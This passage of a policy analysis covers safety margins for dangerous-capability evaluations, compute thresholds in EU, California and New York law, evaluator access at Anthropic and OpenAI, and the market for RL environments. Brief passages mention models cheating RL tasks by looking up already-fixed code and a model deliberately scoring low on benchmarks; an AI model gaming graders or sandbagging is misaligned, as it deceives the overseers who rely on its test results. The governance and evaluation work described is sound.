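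This arrangement does not work for open-weight models, because the testers would have to match everyone who does machine learning research. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble such a team. It does expect a team that keeps repeating the tests to keep up with lone attackers, who mostly depend on published methods that testers can also read. But if those tests find a dangerous capability a year after release, the developer can only warn people, because it cannot recall the weights.

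Attackers can also use published improvements that others paid for, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. For open weights, the relevant budget is therefore that of the richest organisation likely to improve the model and publish the result, regardless of what the attacker can afford.

Goemans and colleagues note that testers also cannot easily imitate governments and others with restricted material, such as undisclosed software flaws or data on unpublished pathogens. They suggest that developers work with national authorities to build better tests. They also accept that a developer may never be able to anticipate everything people will do with a model. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

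### Working out a margin from the current trend

The simplest way to put a number on the margin is to ask how much models will improve before the next test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure progress at METR by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the result has to last $t$ months and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the margin is

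$$M = 2^{t/d}$$

For six months this gives $2^{6/3.6}$, or about 3.2. If a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before any of its models can complete 80-hour tasks half the time, it should act when a model reaches 25 hours. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so this developer would already have to act.

The period should include the time it takes to respond. If a developer tests every six months and then needs two more months to finish the analysis and install safeguards, the margin rises from 3.2 to 4.7.

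But the trend overstates what further training can do for one fixed model. It follows the best models available at each date, and a new model may lead because its base model was trained with more computation and better data. Someone who stole a model in June could not add those improvements by December. The last column below shows the margin if new base models account for half of the doublings, a share chosen for illustration.

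| How long the result must last | Full trend | Half of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.2 |
| 24 months | 100 | 10 |

The full trend suits a developer that wants to prepare for whatever it will have built by the next test. The lower figures are closer to what a thief or a customer could do with today's model. For open weights, the result has to hold indefinitely, so the calculated margin keeps growing. The formula doesn't account for the model's limits, such as its size and what it learned in pre-training, so the margin would eventually exceed what post-training could achieve.

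A fixed model can also exceed the trend if its developer has neglected a skill, as Li and colleagues' gains in cybersecurity suggest. A margin based on average progress could then be too small.

It is also unclear how far a trend in software applies to other dangerous skills. Epoch AI finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL works well. Progress in laboratory biology may be slower, so a factor of 3.2 could be too cautious there, but that is a guess until someone measures the rate of progress.

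The pace of progress also changes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. If the doubling time halved again just after a test, six months would bring a tenfold rise, and a margin of 3.2 would cover only about the first three months.

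A forecast of how much tools and fine-tuning will add to an existing model would fit the problem better than a trend across different models. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, tried to produce one by extending Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gain to estimate how the gains grow over time. They got only very rough rates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They want experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and direct measurements on tests of dangerous skills. Until someone runs those experiments, the overall trend is a rough guide to general ability, but training the model directly is a better guide to any specific skill that matters.

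### Different margins for latent and missing skills

Using the same margin for every failure ignores how differently Qu's three regimes respond to training. If a skill is latent, evaluators can measure much of the margin by giving the model many attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, a margin based on the base model's success rate within 256 attempts would have easily covered the gain in first-attempt success from RL.

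Too few attempts can still mislead, as eight did with MiMo-V2.5. The number of attempts is in effect the safety margin, so evaluators should choose it with the attacker's training run in mind. Even a modest run can include hundreds of thousands of attempts. Where experts have to grade every attempt, as with a plan to grow a pathogen, evaluators can run only a few and should leave a larger gap between the measured result and the threshold.

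When a model can perform every step but never completes the whole task, repeating the task reveals little. METR's practice of correcting failures is more informative, provided the evaluators record how much help the model needed. A model that finishes a simulated attack after two trivial corrections may need only a short training run to finish it alone, so it makes sense to count it as capable. A model that has to be given the answer to every other step is further from finishing the attack alone.

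Neither method helps much if the model lacks a necessary skill or piece of knowledge. METR's guidelines treat a lack of expertise as a real limitation, so evaluators who cannot fix it on the practice tasks still count those failures. That is reasonable for predicting what ordinary users could do with better prompts and tools, but it may be badly wrong for an actor who has the missing material to train on. The amount needed ranges from a few hundred worked examples in Qu's experiments to hundreds of millions of tokens in Yang's.

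How much a model gains in this situation depends mostly on the data. A state laboratory with unpublished results on pathogens and an amateur with a textbook could spend the same amount on computing and end up with very different models, so no single percentage added to a test score would be right for both. Evaluators should train the model on the best data they can get, then state which data they assume attackers don't have. "This model can't help anyone who lacks these laboratory results" is a narrower claim than "this model is far below the threshold", but it is easier to defend, and the authorities can use it to decide which data to protect.

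### The case against a large margin

Large margins cause false alarms. If developers left room for a tenfold rise, many models would trigger safeguards well before they became dangerous, and some would never become dangerous at all. Safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin, and the restrictions on Astra's strongest cyber tools hinder some legitimate defenders.

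A wide enough margin can also make testing pointless, because every new model then crosses the threshold by assumption, whatever its test results. Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds, in this way. Anthropic could accept this because it already had the protections for CB-1. Its recommendations for the industry at the next threshold include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights, which would be far more expensive to adopt on suspicion alone.

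A company that adopts a large margin alone may also lose ground to less careful rivals without making the world much safer. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

These are good arguments against attaching one large margin to one drastic response. They are weaker against a series of warning lines, each with its own response. Let $p$ be the probability that later training takes the model past the threshold before the next test, $H$ the harm that a safeguard would then prevent, and $C$ the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth adopting if

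$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a harm would be a hundred times as large as the cost of a precaution, a 1% chance of that harm is enough to justify the precaution. Extra testing and closer monitoring cost little, so decisions about them should use a wide margin. Withholding a model costs much more and calls for stronger evidence. Publishing weights also calls for a wide margin, because the developer can't correct a mistake later.

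OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how an early warning can work. According to OpenAI, the company first announced that the model might reach the Critical level, then ran further evaluations, and only then concluded that it did. If those evaluations had shown that it didn't, the downside of the false alarm would have been some extra testing.

More frequent testing also reduces the margin. On the current trend, testing every three months instead of six cuts it from 3.2 to 1.8. In 2024, however, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. A rushed test may underestimate ability by more than the shorter interval reduces the margin, so a thorough evaluation twice a year with quick checks in between is a sensible compromise.

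A warning threshold works only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, so a precise safety margin has little value when experts disagree about whether one has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but think those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

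### What outside evaluators may do

Developers now set their own margins case by case, so outsiders need enough access to check them. That access grew considerably in late 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older access terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither.

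Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the newer arrangement, in which a team from METR has access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

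Even so, readers may see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. If a safety margin relies on such evidence, other researchers have to take it on trust.

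OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The stated subjects do not include how much more capable a model could become with further training.

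To measure that directly, an evaluator would have to fine-tune the model or specify training for the developer to run. Neither company's announced terms give evaluators a general right to do either. For its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR received data on pre-training and RL, training compute by domain, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. It also interviewed staff. The list of access quoted by Mowshowitz does not include permission to train a model, though the list may be incomplete.

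Evaluators could still set a better margin from these records than from public trends. Scores from successive stages of a training run show how quickly a skill improves with more RL, and METR can compare them with the compute used in each domain. But the records cover only the training Anthropic chose to do. If the company never trained a model to plan attacks or grow pathogens, its records can't show how the model would respond to that training. To find out, an evaluator would need permission to run it under secure conditions.

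## Do legal thresholds based on training compute miss post-training?

Compute thresholds only partly account for post-training. The EU and California both count the post-training that a developer does on its own model, so a large enough run can push a model over the threshold. But they count all computing operations equally, although some post-training adds far more ability per operation than pre-training does. They also take little account of what other people do with a model after its release. The thresholds are still useful as a first filter, but a model below them is not necessarily weak.

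### What the laws count

A training compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at $10^{25}$. Above it, *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

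The Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this as all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards the threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Training a separate reward model to grade the model's attempts |
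| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
| The earlier training of any existing weights that the developer builds on | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| | Evaluations, and experiments whose only product is what the staff learn |

The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

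The 2026 amendments to the Act seem not to have changed the compute threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, mentions later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, but no change to the threshold.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times higher. That total expressly includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Only developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars face the heaviest duties.

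New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold for the number of operations, and added a condition that the computing cost more than 100 million dollars. The bill also covered a model distilled from a covered one if the new model's own computing cost more than 5 million dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Because of those amendments, the bill's distillation clause may not describe what developers in New York must do now, but it shows how a legislature might handle the problem.

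### Working through a count

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Whether it crosses the EU threshold depends on how much post-training follows.

| Post-training, as a share of pre-training | Total FLOP | Above $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6.06\times10^{24}$ | No |
| 10% | $6.6\times10^{24}$ | No |
| 67% | $1.0\times10^{25}$ | At the line |
| 100% | $1.2\times10^{25}$ | Yes |

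A compute threshold can miss a targeted fine-tune using 1% of the original training compute, however much it changes the model's abilities, because it adds so little to the total. Post-training that doubles the total can put a model over the threshold even if it barely improves those abilities.

The count is also imprecise. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports $8\times10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith may have used $1.04\times10^{25}$. For a model near the threshold, this tolerance can matter more than a round of light post-training.

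The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the developer to track its total training compute throughout, including after release. If an update six months after release takes the total past $10^{25}$ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Long RL runs on an existing model can therefore bring it under the rules without any new pre-training.

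### Computation that stays out of the total

In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI raises three objections to compute-based policies. One is that developers now spend compute in ways that a simple sum of pre-training and post-training doesn't count. Such policies regulate companies including Google, but the objections rest mostly on public data.

Distillation is the clearest example of training compute that the usual count misses. A small model that learns from a large one benefits from all the compute that went into the teacher, but the count includes only the student's own training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Reward models are another example. They largely determine what a model learns from RL, and training one can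 require millions of sample answers, but the EU doesn't count that training.

Whether a legal threshold counts the compute used to generate synthetic data depends on how the rule is drafted. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied heavily on synthetic data, generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The EU counts such compute if the data is private, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not. Even the EU's rule may be hard to apply to newer methods, such as Kimi K2's, in which models generate entire RL environments, including the tools, tasks and grading schemes.

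Some of these gaps are deliberate and defensible. If all of a teacher model's training compute counted toward its distilled model's total, a tiny model distilled from a very large one would count as one of the most advanced in the world, even if it could barely hold a conversation. New York's legislators dealt with this by setting a separate, lower cost threshold for distilled models.

The treatment of RL is less clear. A model in RL spends much of its computation producing attempts, and only some of those attempts may change its weights. The Commission gives a synthetic-data example in which a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it. If training on one sample takes 6 units, generating one takes about 2, so the example uses about 200 units for generation and 60 for training. Counting only the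 weight updates would include only about 23% of the total.

The EU's broad definition of training compute, used for the $10^{25}$ threshold, should include all 260 units. But the Commission uses a narrower definition for models that do not pose systemic risk, the Act's term for risks specific to the most capable models. This definition counts only computation that contributes "directly" to updating the weights. Read strictly, it could exclude most of the computation in an RL run, which matters when someone else modifies one of these smaller models.

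### Equal weight for unequal operations

Epoch AI also objects that even a perfect count of training operations would be misleading, because some operations add more capability than others. OpenAI's o1, at its high setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. The comparison again assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1's scores include the benefit of longer thinking.

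DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented example, because DeepSeek named the base model. RL raised its score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek's published figures for the base model are 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The Commission's rule of thumb for large language models is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. With active parameters for $P$, this gives about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Adding a fifth brings the total to about $4\times10^{24}$, less than half the EU threshold. DeepSeek's R1, built on the same base, was among the strongest reasoning models that anyone could download in early 2025.

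Multiplying post-training compute by a fixed factor before adding it to the total would not solve the problem, because no single factor would be right. The compute-equivalent gains from reasoning training ranged from about 1 to 100 across different tests, so a factor that suited mathematics would be much too high for creative writing. The value of an operation also falls as a developer does more of the same training. Epoch AI adds that the stages interact, since RL works better on a strong base model and with a good reward model.

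Differences in how much capability each training operation adds matter less when a compute threshold is used to filter models than when it is used to measure their capability. If every developer gets a tenfold gain from post-training, the models with the most compute are still the most capable, and the regulator only has to lower the threshold. The filter fails when gains are so uneven that a model with excellent post-training becomes more capable than models with several times its compute.

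The problem may also shrink as RL runs grow. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning-training compute was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, a stage that starts at 10% of pre-training compute catches up within months, and total compute then rises quickly enough for a threshold based on the sum of both stages to reflect the growth. Thresholds are most likely to miss post-training that uses little compute but works unusually well, such as a short run on expert data for a neglected skill.

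### Training by other people

Once a model is on the market, the EU generally doesn't count training by others toward the original developer's total. Under the European Commission's indicative test, whoever modifies the model becomes responsible for the result if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model pre-trained with $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, that threshold is $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP, ignoring the model's small amount of post-training. A fine-tune that uses 1% as much compute as pre-training takes $6\times10^{22}$ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

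If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, the level above which the Commission usually considers a model general-purpose.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It expects few modifiers to exceed the threshold for now. In its *General FAQ*, it presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 would easily exceed it if the reported compute shares are right, but most fine-tuning in this field would fall far below it.

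The two thresholds leave a gap in which a model can exceed the compute line for systemic risk without anyone having to report it. Suppose the original developer uses $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP, just under that line, and another company adds 30%, bringing the total to $1.17\times10^{25}$. The original developer does not have to count the other company's training. The other company has used less than a third of the original compute, so by the indicative test it has not become the provider of a new model. If one company had done all the training, the Act would have presumed that the model posed systemic risk. This can happen with any original model trained on between $7.5\times10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP.

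Several modest modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute used for the model they receive, the total reaches 2.2 times the original, although each company stayed below one-third. The Commission could still step in, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. But it would have to discover the change without being notified.

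When a modification of a systemic-risk model passes the one-third test, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so much training would change the risk. The same reasoning suggests that the original developer should foresee what smaller modifications could do and allow for them in its own risk assessment. Its evaluations could then cover fine-tuning that uses little compute, but the guidelines do not specify how much of it the developer must try.

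California's simpler law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't qualify unless its own training exceeds $10^{26}$ operations.

These rules don't restrain an attacker, who will not notify anyone. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss had a computing budget in the millions of dollars. An optimistic estimate from 2024 puts the price of $10^{25}$ FLOP at about 7 million dollars. At that price, 2 million dollars buys almost $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, enough for a very large fine-tuning run. The law can prepare for such an attacker only through the duties it places on the original developer before release.

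### Thinking time and tools

Epoch AI's remaining objection is that a model's abilities in use depend on more than training. Tools and surrounding software can improve those abilities without adding to the training compute count. Claude Code turned an existing Claude model into a much better programming assistant by giving it tools and a program to work in. OpenAI's o3 also scores much higher with tools than without.

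Toby Ord makes a similar argument about inference, the computation a model does while someone uses it. He argues that governance by training compute could fail if developers improve their models mainly by having them use more inference. The large gains on AIME from more inference illustrate the problem, because a user can pay for them without having access to the weights.

However, the training that teaches a model to use long chains of reasoning does count toward the threshold. The threshold misses the compute used to answer each question, which can be chosen separately each time.

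### The case for a crude first filter

There is a good case for compute thresholds, provided they aren't used to measure danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that the thresholds should only be used to identify models that warrant notification, evaluation and a risk assessment. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this with the EU's rules for online platforms, under which having 45 million monthly users triggers a risk assessment but does not determine what the platform must change.

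Practical advantages matter a lot in a first filter, and training compute has several. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when no capability test is possible, and so can have security in place while the model is still in training. The figure is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check it from records of chip use without seeing the model or its data. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $10^{26}$ operations cost about 70 million dollars.

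They also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts it will usually get a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since the developer can have the model do badly on purpose. But this argument holds only if the training method stays the same. A company that replaces some pre-training with well-chosen RL can use less total compute and lose little or no ability on the tasks it cares about.

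Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and performance, describe pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Developers also fine-tune models so often that measuring and reporting every version would be a great burden.

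The second of these grounds is weaker now, given the reported amounts of RL in Grok 4 and of further training in Composer 2. A rule that ignored post-training would also encourage developers to relabel pre-training as post-training, and Cursor's continued pre-training already blurs the boundary. Repeated reporting is a concern, but the EU keeps the burden manageable by using one running total per developer and a one-third threshold for modifiers.

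Their more durable argument is that evaluations should account for post-training. They want evaluators to fine-tune and otherwise enhance a model before judging it, and to consider likely enhancements when setting the threshold. If post-training improves a model as much as 5 to 20 times the original compute would, as the figures they cite suggest, a regulator who wants to catch every model as capable as an unenhanced $10^{25}$ FLOP model would have to set the compute threshold between $5\times10^{23}$ and $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP. That would also cover many models that pose little risk.

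Epoch AI accepts much of this defence. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where compute spending is highest, and agrees that a threshold may only need to identify which models deserve scrutiny. But it worries that the computation regulators count will make up a shrinking part of what drives capability, until the threshold can no longer identify those models.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents, and post-training improves both. A model with high-impact capabilities falls under the rules whatever its compute, but under the guidelines, developers must notify the Commission only if a model meets the compute threshold or the test for modified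 models. For a model like R1-Zero, the Commission would have to discover the capabilities itself. The developer's duties would then begin only once it learned of the designation, which may be too late if it has already published the weights.

### Does pre-training compute still predict ability?

The defence depends on whether regulators can still infer something from compute about what a model can do after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and 2,400 more that they evaluated themselves. They grouped the post-trained models by the pre-training compute of their base models and estimated the score that only the best 2% at each compute level exceed. This score is a reasonable proxy for what good post-training can achieve with a given base model.

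| Test | Attainable score at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Did the limit hold over time? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 56% | Yes |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42% | Yes |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Less well |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% | No, it rose |

The stability check was to fit a curve to the models from one period, then count how many models from the next period beat it. On the four stable tests, the share of later models that beat the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. The curves also mostly held for the newly evaluated models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026. Mathematics was the main exception.

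This supports using compute as a filter, because models with more pre-training compute consistently had a higher limit after post-training. The base models' scores were a worse guide to that limit, since a base model with more compute sometimes scored lower than one with less. An evaluator who has only a base model may therefore learn more about its potential from its compute than from its raw scores.

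But the advantage over ignoring compute was moderate. The curves predicted the next period's limits with about 20% less error than a single limit for all models. This somewhat understates the value of compute, because even a perfect prediction would have some error on this measure.

A bigger reservation is that the leaderboard scores the four stable tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so the model cannot write out any reasoning. That removes much of what reasoning training adds. The limit moved on the other two tests, where models do write an answer. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4o and o1 show a gain of 29 points on science questions when a model can reason at length. The stable limits are therefore better evidence about knowledge than about what post-trained models can do in normal use.

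For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test between the earliest and latest models in the data, but only from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test. Better post-training does not explain all of this, because newer small models are also trained on much more text, which takes more pre-training compute at the same size. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared models by compute, the later gains in mathematics came mainly from the models with the most compute.

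The tests did not cover dangerous skills. Hacking is like mathematics in that a computer can check the result, while much of the biological knowledge that worries evaluators is closer to what MMLU-Pro tests. If the pattern carries over to them, a compute threshold should be better at catching models that know dangerous biology than models that can break into computers.

### Pressure to raise the threshold

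Political pressure in the EU has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany pushed for this to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports, citing an internal note, that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

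The case for raising the threshold is sensible but incomplete. The Act is aimed at the most advanced models, and $10^{25}$ FLOP no longer singles them out. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers smaller companies. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler list considerations on both sides and think it isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down.

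With a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, a model pre-trained with $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP could receive 90% as much compute again in post-training without triggering the presumption. The Commission would then have to rely more on designating models itself, which requires spotting capable ones without a notification. The method used by Zhang, Jin and colleagues could help, since they recovered nearly the same limits for about a fifth of the full evaluation cost by choosing which models to test. If many more than 2% of new models at some level of compute beat the old limit, post-training has probably improved enough to make the threshold out of date.

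## Could rules track post-training data and spending instead?

Spending on post-training data would make a poor legal trigger, because a small, well-chosen dataset can add more dangerous skill than a large and expensive one. A record of the subjects a developer has trained its model on would be more useful, mainly to guide evaluators. For the leading developers, rules that apply to the whole company work better than a count of tasks or dollars.

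The search for alternatives to compute thresholds has become more urgent. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume that developers make models more capable by scaling up pre-training. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, California's threshold. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer there if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

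### What developers buy

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers how the market for post-training data works. Developers buy or build RL environments and tasks for them. Each task has a prompt and a grader. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, the prompt might ask for a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one. Developers can also use the environments and tasks to test models or to produce demonstrations, which are successful attempts used for supervised fine-tuning.

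According to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), software engineers usually build the environment, while doctors, lawyers, accountants and other specialists write the tasks, solutions and marking schemes. Much of the work goes into stopping the model from cheating. For example, a model that has to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

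The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128, because a model learns nothing through RL from a task it always fails. A developer may include some harder tasks that become learnable later in the run, and drop tasks once the model solves them about 70% of the time.

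| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At the prices above, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Barber and Denain point out that compute still costs far more. OpenAI's projected bill for research compute in 2026 was about $19 billion.

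But how much that computing achieves depends heavily on the data. In pre-training, a model can learn from every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that in RL a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a grade, and a pass/fail grade carries at most one bit of information. A bad grader can therefore waste a lot of computing. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task, so choosing a $200 task to save money is a mistake if it teaches the model nothing. Mechanize obviously benefits if developers spend more on tasks, but the reasoning is sound.

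More than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of them, and that OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. They also believe that one large supplier, Surge, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

### What a developer could report

A regulator could ask developers how much they spend on post-training data each year, how many tasks it includes, and which subjects those tasks cover. The subjects would add the most information beyond training compute, because two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in hacking skill if only one developer has bought thousands of security tasks.

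The list would also help an evaluator judge how much a model might gain from further training. If a model scores low on hacking despite extensive security training, that suggests easy gains are scarce. A model that gets the same score without such training has much more room to improve, so evaluators should try fine-tuning it before anyone relies on the result.

Spending alone would be a misleading measure. Suppose a law applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million on post-training a model. It would cover Thomson Reuters, which spent about $40 million on its legal model, but probably miss Li and colleagues, who improved open-weight models' hacking scores despite severe funding constraints. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss used 264 hacking challenges for training, and a set of that size would cost about $53,000 to $530,000 at market prices. Any threshold low enough to cover such a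 purchase would also cover ordinary businesses.

Counting tasks works no better, because a task is not a standard unit. A spreadsheet environment may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one. Developers can also produce some tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs and kept 21,336 as tasks, after checking that at least one test failed before each change and passed after it. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many tasks at market prices would have cost between $5 million and $49 million, but a company that extracts them with a program pays far less.

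The cost is also hard to assign to a particular model. A developer pays for an environment once, reuses it for later models, and trains them on records of earlier attempts. If a law counted only new purchases, a company with a large library of environments and records could train a very capable model while reporting almost no spending.

Subject labels are more informative but have a serious gap. Defenders and attackers both practise on security challenges, so a security label doesn't show which use the training is for. A developer that truthfully reports only office work might also make its model a better attacker, because that training could fix general weaknesses that can limit hacking, as they did with gpt-oss.

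Developers will also resist publishing the details. Barber and Denain list secrecy about training priorities among the reasons companies build environments themselves, and suppliers of environments often don't know how customers use them. Confidential reporting to a regulator or an outside evaluator would partly avoid this problem, but the records can be hard to interpret even with good access. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

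A spending threshold could also make models less safe. Reliable graders need many rounds of expensive checking, so a company just under the threshold might accept worse graders to stay under it. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

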